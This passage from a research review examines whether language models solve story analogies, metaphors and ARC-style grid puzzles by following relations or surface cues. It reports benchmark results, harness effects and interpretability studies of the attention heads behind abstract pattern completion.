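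A solver reads the source story and picks the better analogy from the other two. Both are about Cindy and contain a shop, a high price, a disappointment and a low opinion of the records, so they differ only in what causes what. Julius's low opinion of the pears gives him a reason to want them, while in the last story Cindy's failure gives her a reason for her low opinion of the records, as the fox's failure does in Aesop's fable.

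Researchers call this a far comparison, because neither candidate has characters like those in the source. In a near comparison, both candidates do, as when an eagle and a sportsman replace the hawk and the hunter.

### Eighteen stories

Webb and colleagues gave the stories to GPT-3 and to 54 students. GPT-3 had beaten students on letter strings and digit matrices, but the students were clearly better on the stories, and 15 of them got every answer right. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 0.37 times the students' odds, so on a problem that 85 percent of students solved, it would succeed about 68 percent of the time. GPT-3 beat chance on near comparisons, but on far ones its lead over chance was too small to rule out luck. The students did well on both. The newly released GPT-4 was nearly perfect on near comparisons and got 27 of 36 far ones right.

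Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 was biased toward the story it saw first. It chose the right story in 16 of 18 cases when that story came first, but in only 11 when it came second. When they ran the far comparisons again, the counts were 18 and 13. The 240 people they recruited online were right 78 percent of the time whether the right story came first or second. This difference from people shows that GPT-4 chose unreliably, but not that it was matching words, because the position of an answer has nothing to do with wording or causes.

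Their second test checked whether solvers were relying on wording. In many of the sets, the right story follows the source sentence by sentence. Where Julius thinks that the pears seem rotten, Cindy thinks that the records look bad. A solver could match the sentences and ignore the causes, so Lewis and Mitchell rewrote each right story to remove the parallel. GPT-4's score fell from 86 to 72 percent, and people's fell from 78 to 70. GPT-4's score fell more, but its drop was only five answers out of 36, and Lewis and Mitchell don't treat the difference as established.

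In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025) gave newer models each far comparison 100 times, with the right story first in half of the trials. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B scored 85 percent and GPT-4o scored 82, while the students in Webb and colleagues' experiment had scored 85. When the models first wrote themselves hints about the stories, their scores rose to 92 and 89 percent. Writing the hints let the models reason before answering. In one hint, a model wrote that a character acted from impatience and not in revenge, which nearly gives the answer to that problem.

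They also tried a much cruder method. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each story into a list of numbers, then picked the candidate whose list was closest to the source story's. This was right for 78 percent of the stories. The method doesn't work out what caused what, yet it did as well as Lewis and Mitchell's participants. A score of 80 or 85 percent on these stories is therefore weak evidence that a model or a person follows causes.

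In one set of stories, a mockingbird sings for a squirrel and hopes for seeds, but the squirrel refuses because she dislikes his singing. In the right match, a mother refuses her son a loan because his gift is junk. In the wrong match, she refuses because he has been wasting his time. The two matches differ only in the reason for the refusal, and this was one of four sets on which the models did much worse than people. Of the four models that Inani and colleagues tested, only the small GPT-4o-mini tended to do badly on the same stories as people, and only when it answered without hints.

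### When looks and plot disagree

Eighteen sets are too few to properly separate surface similarity from shared relations. Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023) built the 1,096 problems in *ARN* from short stories that paid volunteers wrote to illustrate proverbs. Two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb, and as similar on the surface if they match on at least three of five features: characters, relationships, actions, goals and locations.

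The hardest problems include a wrong answer that resembles the source story on the surface but has different relations. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example whose source story is about a man with too many projects who keeps working hard until his boss offers him a raise. The right match is about a couple who come through a breakup and are about to celebrate an anniversary. The wrong match is also about trouble at work, but it ends in rejection.

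Sourati and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers, where guessing would give 50:

| Right story | Wrong story | People | GPT-4 | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the source | Looks different | 98.6 | 94.0 | 84.3 |
| Looks like the source | Looks like the source | 97.2 | 92.5 | 71.5 |
| Looks different | Looks different | 96.8 | 57.1 | 12.6 |
| Looks different | Looks like the source | 91.4 | 29.1 | 1.0 |

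SBERT, a relative of BERT, picks the story whose content is most similar overall. When the story that looked most similar also had matching relations, GPT-4 did almost as well as people. When the look-alike did not have matching relations, GPT-4 usually chose it anyway and did much worse than chance.

Some features of the benchmark exaggerate the contrast. When the right story had to look different, the researchers picked the one that SBERT itself rated least similar to the source among those with the same proverb, so SBERT's near-zero scores are partly a result of the selection method. The third row isn't a neutral case, because the wrong story was usually still closer to the source than the right one. The human scores come from two research assistants who each answered 120 problems. A shared proverb is also a looser link than a shared chain of causes, since it only requires two stories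 to have the same moral.

High scores on the hardest problems can also be misleading. UnifiedQA-11B, a question-answering model, got 74.6 percent of them right, far more than GPT-4, but only 60.7 percent of the easiest. Sourati and colleagues point out that a solver could do well on the hardest problems just by choosing the less similar story. A model that follows relations has to do well in all four rows.

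GPT-4 may have been able to see the moral despite its low score. The researchers showed models a few solved examples in which the solver writes down the proverb behind each story before choosing. This raised the GPT models' scores by as much as 30 points on problems whose right answer looked different from the source, and slightly lowered them on the others.

Reasoning in steps does not always help. Khojasteh and colleagues asked two small models, each with about 8 billion weights, to compare the events of the stories step by step, without solved examples. The models scored 79 and 75 percent when the right story looked like the source, and 42 and 41 percent when it did not.

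The same researchers then gave the matching to a separate program, much like the Structure-Mapping Engine. A language model split each story into events, and the program paired events one to one by how similar their descriptions were. On right answers that looked different, this method scored 24 and 20 percent, worse than the small models alone. The scores rose to 47 and 46 percent when the language model first redescribed each event in general terms, so that having too many projects and losing a partner both became struggles. This improvement from re-representation supports Hofstadter's view that finding the right description is a large part of making an analogy. But 47 percent is still below chance, so the small models' redescriptions were not good enough.

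### What a model's activations contain

A model might represent that two stories share a moral and still give the wrong answer. Researchers check for this by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, which are the numbers its units produce as it processes a text. If the probe can pick out the matching stories, the activations contain information about the match, though the model may not use it.

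*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with a model's own answers on stories from the same benchmark. The probe or the model had to rank candidate stories by how well they matched a given one. In one true match, the narrator of the first story cries over the hard early days of a business but regrets nothing, and in the second story a young presenter in a village grows stronger with every setback.

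They scored each ranking by average precision. Suppose there are two true matches and a model ranks them first and fourth. At the first match, the only story ranked so far is correct, which gives 1. At the second, two of the four stories so far are correct, which gives 0.5. The score is the mean of these, 0.75. A ranking with every true match at the top scores 1.

For stories, probes trained on the small Llama models' activations averaged 0.35, the same as the models' own answers. Comparing the activations for similarity, without training a probe, gave 0.32, so training added very little. Given one true match and one false one, the two Llama models that the researchers questioned ranked the true one higher 49 and 45 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

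The gap in the title comes from another task, which was to find parallel phrases, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened", in Augustine's Latin sermons. Probes scored 0.93, while the same small models' answers scored about 0.18. But parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a rule that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, so the probes may have detected little more than position. The researchers shuffled the candidates when they questioned the models, which removed that clue and made the comparison unfair.

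The larger models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, scored 0.82 on the stories and ranked the true match above the false one 89 percent of the time. On Augustine they scored 0.90 and 0.91 without the clue from position. GPT-4 had chosen correctly in 68 percent of Sourati and colleagues' problems overall. The two percentages come from different mixtures of easy and hard cases, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

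McGovern and colleagues give only totals for the newer models, though their results when the look-alike is wrong would be more informative. The false matches included look-alikes, so a model that ranked stories by surface resemblance alone could not have done this well. The stories have been public for years, and some may have been in the newer models' training data. That matters less than it would for a puzzle with a fixed solution, because the model had to rank a newly sampled set of stories each time.

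### New metaphors

Many of the proverbs in these stories are metaphors, and understanding a metaphor takes more than spotting a likeness. Donvito and Lieto describe how a hearer understands "my lawyer is a shark", according to the theory that metaphors are category statements. The hearer forms a category such as vicious, aggressive beings, places the lawyer in it, and carries over only the relevant properties, which do not include having fins. A model could interpret this sentence correctly from memory, because people have explained it so often. A useful test needs metaphors that are both new and good, which are hard to find when a model has trained on a large part of the internet.

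For *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (2023), Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak translated metaphors from Serbian poetry into English and asked GPT-4 and a group of college students to explain them in their own words. Human judges, who did not know that an AI system was involved, rated GPT-4's explanations above the students'. A literary critic also rated GPT-4's readings of several new English poems as good or excellent.

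They also reversed some of the metaphors, much as Ichien and Holyoak later did with "day is the life of evening". Both GPT-4 and the students showed signs of following the cooperative principle, the assumption that a speaker means something sensible, by looking for a reading that made the reversed version worth saying.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could do more than repeat stock explanations. It is less clear that GPT-4 worked out the mapping better than the students did, because judges may reward full, fluent answers and the students may not have written much. One critic's opinion of a few poems is also a small sample. A strength of the design is that GPT-4 had to write the interpretation itself, so it could not pick the right answer from a list by matching a shared word.

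Other tests of metaphor do supply the answers. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) evaluated models on several datasets and tasks and found that word overlap and sentence length affected performance more than the presence of a metaphor did. Suppose a model has to decide whether "The manager bulldozed her plan through the committee" implies "The manager forced her plan through the committee". The sentences differ in one word, so a model that says yes whenever two sentences are nearly identical will be right. It would also say yes, wrongly, if the second sentence had "withdrew" in place of "forced".

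Their finding counts against the claim that high scores on such datasets show an understanding of metaphor, but it does not show that models lack that understanding. A model that does about as well on metaphorical sentences as on literal ones may be using overlap for both, or it may understand both equally well. Replacing "forced" with "withdrew" would separate these possibilities, because it changes the right answer but not the overlap. Overlap also can't explain the results on the Serbian metaphors, where GPT-4 had no answer to compare with the text.

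There is little evidence on newer models. Donvito and Lieto wrote in 2026 that nobody had systematically assessed systems as recent as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor. McGovern and colleagues' rankings partly fill this gap for stories, but not for metaphor.

### People are swayed by looks too

People can make analogies, yet they are also sensitive to surface features, which critics often treat as a sign of statistical matching in language models. People's scores fell when Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the right stories, and the two research assistants did worse when the wrong story looked like the source. In the study of popular films that Gentner describes, surface resemblance more than doubled the share of people who used the right film.

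The size of the effect is a better guide. Between the easiest and hardest problems in Sourati and colleagues' benchmark, the assistants' scores fell by 7 points and GPT-4's fell by 65. The film study isn't a fair comparison for GPT-4's drop, because its participants had to think of a film themselves, and people find it much easier to judge a match when both stories are in front of them. GPT-4 was given all three stories and still usually chose the look-alike. That was a large difference between models and people in 2023, even allowing for how the researchers picked the stories.

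Working conditions may partly explain the difference. People, too, relied more on surface resemblance in Waltz and colleagues' experiment when they had other things to remember. GPT-4 usually had to answer at once, and the GPT models did much better on the deceptive stories when worked examples led them to write out each story's moral first. Both results suggest that a solver can be capable of following relations but still fall back on surface resemblance when it can't work them out first.

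## Do machines that solve unfamiliar visual puzzles find the intended rule?

In 2019 François Chollet, who distinguished local from extreme generalisation, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Its puzzles consist of small coloured grids, and each has its own rule. They contain no words, so a solver cannot rely on familiar ones as it can with stories.

A puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. In each pair, the second grid is the first after some change. The solver works out the change and applies it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every square is right. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, discuss a puzzle that goes roughly like this (the shapes here are illustrative):

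| | Shapes before, from top to bottom | Shapes after |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red square (4 cells), blue bar (6), green cross (5), grey square (4) | blue bar, green cross |
| Example 2 | yellow bar (3), pink cross (5), orange square (4) | pink cross |
| New grid | blue bar (6), red square (4), yellow bar (3), green cross (5) | ? |

The intended rule is to delete the top and bottom shapes, which leaves the red square and the yellow bar. Finding that answer takes an analogy in the narrow sense, with the examples as the source and the new grid as the target. The blue bar in the new grid corresponds to the red square in example 1 because both are at the top. A solver that matched shapes by appearance would wrongly delete the red square and the yellow bar, since both disappeared in the examples.

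Two other rules look plausible:

| Rule | Does it reproduce both examples? | What it leaves in the new grid |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the top and bottom shapes | Yes | red square, yellow bar |
| Delete the two smallest shapes | Yes | blue bar, green cross |
| Delete every shape of the smallest size | No, it leaves the orange square in example 2 | blue bar, red square, green cross |

Nothing in the examples rules out deleting the two smallest shapes, so a solver has to bring some knowledge to the puzzle. Chollet tried to limit this to what nearly all people share from early in life: knowledge of objects, number, and basic geometry and spatial relations. Solvers should also assume that the simplest rule is right. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that Chollet's list is incomplete, because some puzzles need logical operations such as AND and NOT. Still, the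 puzzles need far less outside knowledge than a story or a word analogy does.

### The record

Machines did badly at first. The best program from the 2020 competition solved 17 percent of an ARC-AGI-1 test set, and the winner in 2024 solved about 54 percent of another. Soon afterwards a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 reached 88 percent. Chollet and his co-workers then released ARC-AGI-2, which leaves out puzzles that brute force can solve and whose puzzles usually combine several rules. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the released version of o3 scored 53 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

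That gap has closed. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with a small language model that NVIDIA researchers had adapted to the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent in the results the ARC Prize Foundation released on December 4, 2026, and that the best, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 percent. Entries ran offline on hidden puzzles, so they could not look up answers. Large commercial models score higher, and ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent.

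The human baseline of 100 percent on these tests means only that at least one person solved each puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the average person at 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 60 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The best machines therefore score well above the average person on both.

Practice on similar puzzles explains part of the rise in scores. o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were reportedly trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and other models probably were too. Such training can teach a model the format and the kinds of change that puzzle writers often use, but it can't teach the rule of a hidden puzzle.

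### Games with no instructions

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* also criticizes ARC for giving the solver all the information at the start, so that the solver never has to explore. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, requires exploration by putting a system into a simple game without stating the rules or the goal. At each step the system sees a 64-by-64 grid and a list of permitted actions. The score compares the number of actions the system takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played, and 100 percent means matching or beating that human baseline on every level.

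According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the best verified score on unpublished games was 0.51 percent in March and 7.78 percent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent. The difference came from the harness, the software around the model that shows it each new screen and controls what it can remember. Later models have similar gaps:

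| Model | Standard harness | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an alternative, the provider adapter, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of losing them. OpenAI had found the problem with the standard harness in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), explains that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time.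 The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the amount of text the model produced to a sixth.

The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the point. The adapter contains no rules or solutions for the games. Remembering why one made the last move is an auxiliary demand, as counting arguably was in the letter puzzles. A person who forgot their reasons after every turn would do badly too. But the adapter makes it harder to compare companies, because each company preserves reasoning in its own way and outsiders can't read what it keeps. That is a good reason to publish both scores.

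With its memory intact, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels, so it wasn't finding the rules by trying everything.

### Writing the rule as a program

Many strong systems solve the grid puzzles by writing code. In the solver from the company Poetiq, described in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, a language model writes a program meant to turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid. The system runs the program, checks the result and has the model repair any errors, then combines several independent runs. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, calls this kind of refinement loop the defining theme of 2025.

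*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a similar design that scored 87.22 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Several agents, each a copy of the model, work separately to write and test programs, and another reviews their solutions and revises the answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tests guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions. It saves the confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files, which it can still read after its working memory fills up. The same system scored 75.56 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard.

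A program that deletes the topmost shape will do so whatever that shape's colour or size, so it applies the role of "topmost" to whichever shape fills it. The model may well have produced the program because it was trained on many like it, but the program's answer depends on the relation between the shapes, not on statistical resemblance to earlier grids.

Testing a program on the examples, however, cannot rule out an unintended rule that fits them. In the puzzle above, testing would reject "delete every shape of the smallest size" but accept "delete the two smallest shapes", which reproduces both examples. The official scoring partly compensates by allowing two answers per puzzle, so a solver undecided between two rules can submit an answer for each.

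In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger test how far a system can get without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, looks for the program that best compresses the examples. A program that stored each "after" grid would make no errors but would be as long as the grids themselves. "Delete the top and bottom shapes" also makes no errors and is very short, so it compresses the examples better. AlexNot searches by evolution, keeping and varying the more promising programs, and uses hand-written detectors for basic ideas such as those on Chollet's list.

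It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. That score is far below those of the 2026 winners but comparable to those of the top three entries of 2025, though on different puzzles. Combined with the 2025 winner's neural network, it scored 31.53 percent on the competition leaderboard, so the two methods seem to solve partly different puzzles.

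AlexNot can solve some puzzles without learning anything from human text, so a correct answer alone is not evidence of a humanlike process. Its success also depends on the commands its designers gave it. If they had included a short command for "smallest two" and none for "top" and "bottom", the unintended rule would have been the shorter program. The old complaint about hand-coding in the Structure-Mapping Engine and Copycat therefore applies to AlexNot too.

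GPT-6 Astra fares better against that complaint. ARC Prize reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact models, writing their mechanics as logical rules, and developed its own shorthand to track the state of the game and plan moves. Redescribing a confusing screen this way is a form of re-representation. Kambhampati warns that a model's written steps may play no part in its answer. That warning has less force here, at least in the standard harness, where notes are the main thing the model retains of its earlier thinking.

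Some of the other high scores depended more on engineers' work. Claude models reached 99 percent on the public games with Zeng and colleagues' harness, which directs a model to write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on those games rose from 13.3 to 85.1 percent with the harness described in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which makes the model attach a prediction to every batch of actions. The models still had to find the rules, but people had told them to do so by forming and testing hypotheses.

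### What the models said the rule was

Mitchell's group built a simpler set of puzzles to check whether a solver has grasped the intended idea. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) sorts ARC-style puzzles into 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and varies each concept across many puzzles. People far outperformed the programs of the time. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reports that GPT-4 was also well behind people, and that a version given the puzzles as pictures did even worse.

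By 2025 the best models matched people on accuracy, so Beger, Yi and colleagues asked three of them to give the rule along with the answer. The models received each grid in the usual format, as rows of numbers with a digit for each colour. On the real version of the puzzle about top and bottom shapes, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the intended rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the colour's number, and remove the first two. That rule fits the examples but gave the wrong answer. o3's rule was to delete every shape of the smallest size, which does not fit the examples.

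The researchers sorted the stated rules into intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, and wrong:

| | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

In another puzzle the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude and Gemini both gave rules about how often each number appeared, but happened to get the right grid. Across the whole set, people's rules more often mentioned objects, such as shapes and lines, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. This is good evidence that these models found the intended idea less often than their accuracy suggests.

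A model could make up its stated rule after choosing an answer, as Kambhampati's work on written reasoning suggests. Here, though, the rule matched the model's answer in more than 90 percent of the cases the researchers checked, including wrong answers.

The comparison with people is weaker. For about 19 percent of people's correct grids, the stated rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were unintended, the human share of unintended rules would be about 26 percent, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap may be smaller than the table shows. People also saw pictures, so they would not think to rank colours by code number. Beger and colleagues reply that claims about humanlike reasoning in models rest on scores from the numerical format, so it is fair to examine what models do with it.

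When the puzzles were shown as pictures, grid accuracy instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 got only 29.2 percent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent, and Gemini got 5.8 percent right but stated the rule for 23.5 percent. The models often understood the change but failed to draw the result.

### Does a model that has the rule use it reliably?

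Later tests ask more of each rule. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, reasoned that someone who understands a rule can do more than apply it forwards. They gave five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and added five jobs:

- write a program for the rule
- judge whether other pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that does
- repair a pair that breaks it
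- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid

The best model managed all five on 58 percent of puzzles and the worst on 21 percent. Each model's share was 25 to 52 percentage points below its ordinary accuracy. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made, no model exceeded 8 percent.

Part of the drop comes from requiring a solver to complete all five jobs. With an independent 85 percent chance on each, it would complete all five only 44 percent of the time. Nobody gave the five jobs to people, so we don't know how far human scores would fall. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort.

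The researchers stress that models contradicted rules they had formalised correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer to another job was wrong, the two agreed only about a fifth of the time. But a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a right program. Each job also began in a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again from the examples, without access to the program it had written. The result is better evidence that models infer rules unreliably from one attempt to the next than that they can't use a rule they already have.

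Results from a much larger version of ConceptARC support the same conclusion. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly available language models they tested, solved 63.5 percent of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 percent.

If the model either had a puzzle's rule or lacked it, it would get all ten grids right on about 63 percent of puzzles and none on the rest. If its errors fell at random, it would get all ten right on about 1 percent. The actual figure lies between these, so the model probably had a firm rule for some puzzles and a partial one for many others. Errors in copying large grids would also lower the figure. Scores were high on puzzles about the centre of a figure (83 percent) and low on puzzles that require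 comparing objects, such as "same and different" (36 percent) or ordering them (40 percent). Comparing objects is closest to the relational matching that psychologists study.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on these puzzles alone. It got 17.6 percent of the grids right with three examples of each puzzle and 77.4 percent with 24. The second score was higher than that of any of the language models, which had seen only three examples. The stronger solvers need fewer examples, and how many they need depends on their prior knowledge.

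These models are smaller than the ones that now score above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and the 2025 study of stated rules has not been repeated on GPT-6 or its rivals. Those high scores refute the claim that learning systems can only reproduce familiar answers. To get hidden puzzles exactly right that often, a system has to extract a relation from a few examples and apply it to a grid that looks different. But a score doesn't show whether the system used the rule the puzzle's author intended or another that gave the same grid. One way to find out would be to renumber the colours, because Gemini's rule for the stacked shapes could then give a different answer, while the intended rule would not.

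ARC also makes the analogy easier in two ways. Like most analogy tests, it supplies both the source and the target, so it doesn't test whether a solver would notice the analogy unprompted. The rule also normally applies unchanged, whereas Copycat's hardest puzzles require changing it, as when "next letter" has to become "previous letter" for xyz. A grid version could stack the shapes in the examples and put them side by side in the new grid, so that the solver has to decide whether "delete the top and bottom shapes" should become "delete the leftmost and rightmost shapes." ARC can include few such puzzles because each one must have a single correct answer.

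## What happens inside a language model when it solves an analogy?

A correct answer to a grid or letter-string puzzle doesn't reveal the method that produced it. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can record every number the network computes on the way to an answer, change some of those numbers, and see whether the answer changes. Several groups have done this with analogy problems. The models they studied had at most about 72 billion weights and are older and weaker than the systems that lead the ARC rankings, whose makers keep the weights private.

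### What an attention head does

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to score every possible next token.

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one position to another. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, divide a head's work into determining which earlier positions matter and determining what to copy from them. In their example, a text mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". A common type of head, the induction head, finds the earlier "Aunt" and raises the score of "Sally", the word that followed it.

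An induction head completes a passage by repeating an earlier one, so it can't help when the tokens are new. To test whether a model can continue a pattern without this kind of copying, researchers need problems that repeat the pattern with different tokens.

### A pattern made of random tokens

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built such problems from random word fragments and gave them to Meta's Llama 3 70B. In this one, the model has to complete the third line:

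- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, ?

The answer is "ks" because the last item in each line repeats the first, a pattern Yang and colleagues call ABA. In their other pattern, ABB, the last item repeats the middle one. Given two completed lines as examples, the model got 95 percent of the problems right.

Association can't explain this score, because the fragments were random and none carried over from one line to the next. The rule about variety that might explain the baboons' success with pairs can't explain it either, because ABA and ABB lines are equally varied: each contains two different tokens, one of them twice. To tell them apart, a solver has to register which positions match.

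Yang and colleagues proposed that the model does this in three stages, each carried out by its own group of heads:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, act on the last item of each finished line. At the second "iac", they find the matching token and pass on its position in the line, but not its identity. The vector now records something like "same as the first item", a role that the researchers call the variable A. The second "ptest" gets the same variable.
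2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, act at the end of the unfinished line. They continue a sequence of variables as an ordinary induction head continues a sequence of words. Both finished lines ended in A, so they predict A.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in the later layers, find the token that fills the role of A in the unfinished line and raise the score of "ks".

The last stage works only if the model keeps track that A stands for "ks" in this line and for "iac" in another. LISA binds roles to their fillers by timing. Following earlier research, Yang and colleagues assume that a language model adds a role marker to the vector at the token's own position. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. In its experiments, shifting the vectors of words such as "Berlin" within a small part of a model's vector space changed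 which attributes the model predicted.

### Copying a state from one problem into another

To test the three stages, Yang and colleagues used causal mediation. They ran the model on two problems, copied the output of one head from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer moved as their account predicted. The method depends on a careful choice of problems, such as this pair:

| | ABA problem | ABB problem |
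|---|---|---|
| Finished line | iac, ilege, iac | ilege, iac, iac |
| Finished line | ptest, yi, ptest | yi, ptest, ptest |
| Unfinished line | ks, ixe, ? | ixe, ks, ? |
| Answer | ks | ks |

The answer to both problems is "ks", which is the first item in the ABA problem and the middle item in the ABB problem. Suppose the researchers copy a head's output from the ABB problem into the ABA problem. If that output represents the token "ks", the answer should stay the same. If it represents the role "middle item", the model should shift towards "ixe", the middle item in the ABA problem. Because "ixe" is wrong in both problems, that shift could not come from copying the answer.

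The researchers measured the shift with this formula, where L is the model's score for a token before the copying and L* its score afterwards:

s = [L*(ixe) − L*(ks)] − [L(ixe) − L(ks)]

For example, if the copying lowers the score of "ks" from 9 to 8 and raises the score of "ixe" from 4 to 6 (illustrative numbers), then s = (6 − 8) − (4 − 9) = 3, a shift towards the predicted wrong answer.

Some heads in the early and middle layers produced such shifts, at the positions expected for the abstraction and induction heads. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers used two ABA problems that differed only in the order of the tokens in the unfinished line, so the answer had the same role in both but was a different token. Copying between these problems changed the preferred token mainly through heads in the later layers. The three groups of heads hardly overlapped.

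These tests show that the heads can influence the answer, but not that the model needs them. Yang and colleagues therefore switched heads off, starting with those that had the highest scores for a given stage, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all of the model's heads to get the same drop. The result was the same for all three groups of heads, although this test used only 20 problems.

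The variables were not perfectly abstract. Across problems, the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads were similar mainly when the role was the same, but also somewhat when the token was the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to tokens might explain why a model's reasoning varies with the subject matter, as people's does.

Yang and colleagues later extended the study to 13 models and added letter-string and verbal analogies. They found the three stages in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The results for GPT-2, the oldest family, were unclear.

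### What the examples contribute

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, asked whether a model builds this machinery while reading the examples or already has it. She studied three smaller models, including Google's Gemma 2 2B, which got 17 percent of ABA problems right after one example and 99 percent after ten. Mostly the same heads influenced the answer regardless of the number of examples, and their influence grew up to eightfold with more examples.

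She then copied the heads' outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one, and accuracy on ABA problems rose from 17 to 88 percent. She also tested prompts with no examples, just two tokens and a gap, which contain no rule to follow. The model's completions fitted ABA 1 percent of the time without the copied outputs and 56 percent of the time with them. Given the same two tokens, the model tended to repeat the first when the outputs came from ABA problems and the second when they came from ABB problems. So the weights could already implement either rule, and the examples signaled which one to use.

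In Llama 3.1 8B, outputs from the induction heads worked just as well when they came from problems with entirely different tokens. In the other two models, these outputs kept about 70 and 50 percent of their effect on ABA problems with one example. The rule is partly separate from the tokens, to a degree that varies between models, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' caveat.

Copying experiments can mislead. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on tasks such as arithmetic and dates. One head in a Qwen model seemed to control the adding and subtracting of clock times. Removing it hurt performance, its output contained readable information about the task, and restoring that output repaired 82 percent of the damage. But copying the output from an addition problem into a subtraction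 problem did not make the model add. The addition answer's score rose, but it rose more when Quirke copied the output from another subtraction problem, so the head carried general context and not the operation.

Yang and colleagues' study holds up against this criticism better than most, because the two problems in the table share an answer and differ only in the rule. But they measured how far the model's preference moved, not how often its answer changed. Wessel counted changed answers, but in her most striking test the prompt had no rule of its own for the copied signal to override. Quirke's method also succeeded in a case of that kind.

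### How much the three stages explain

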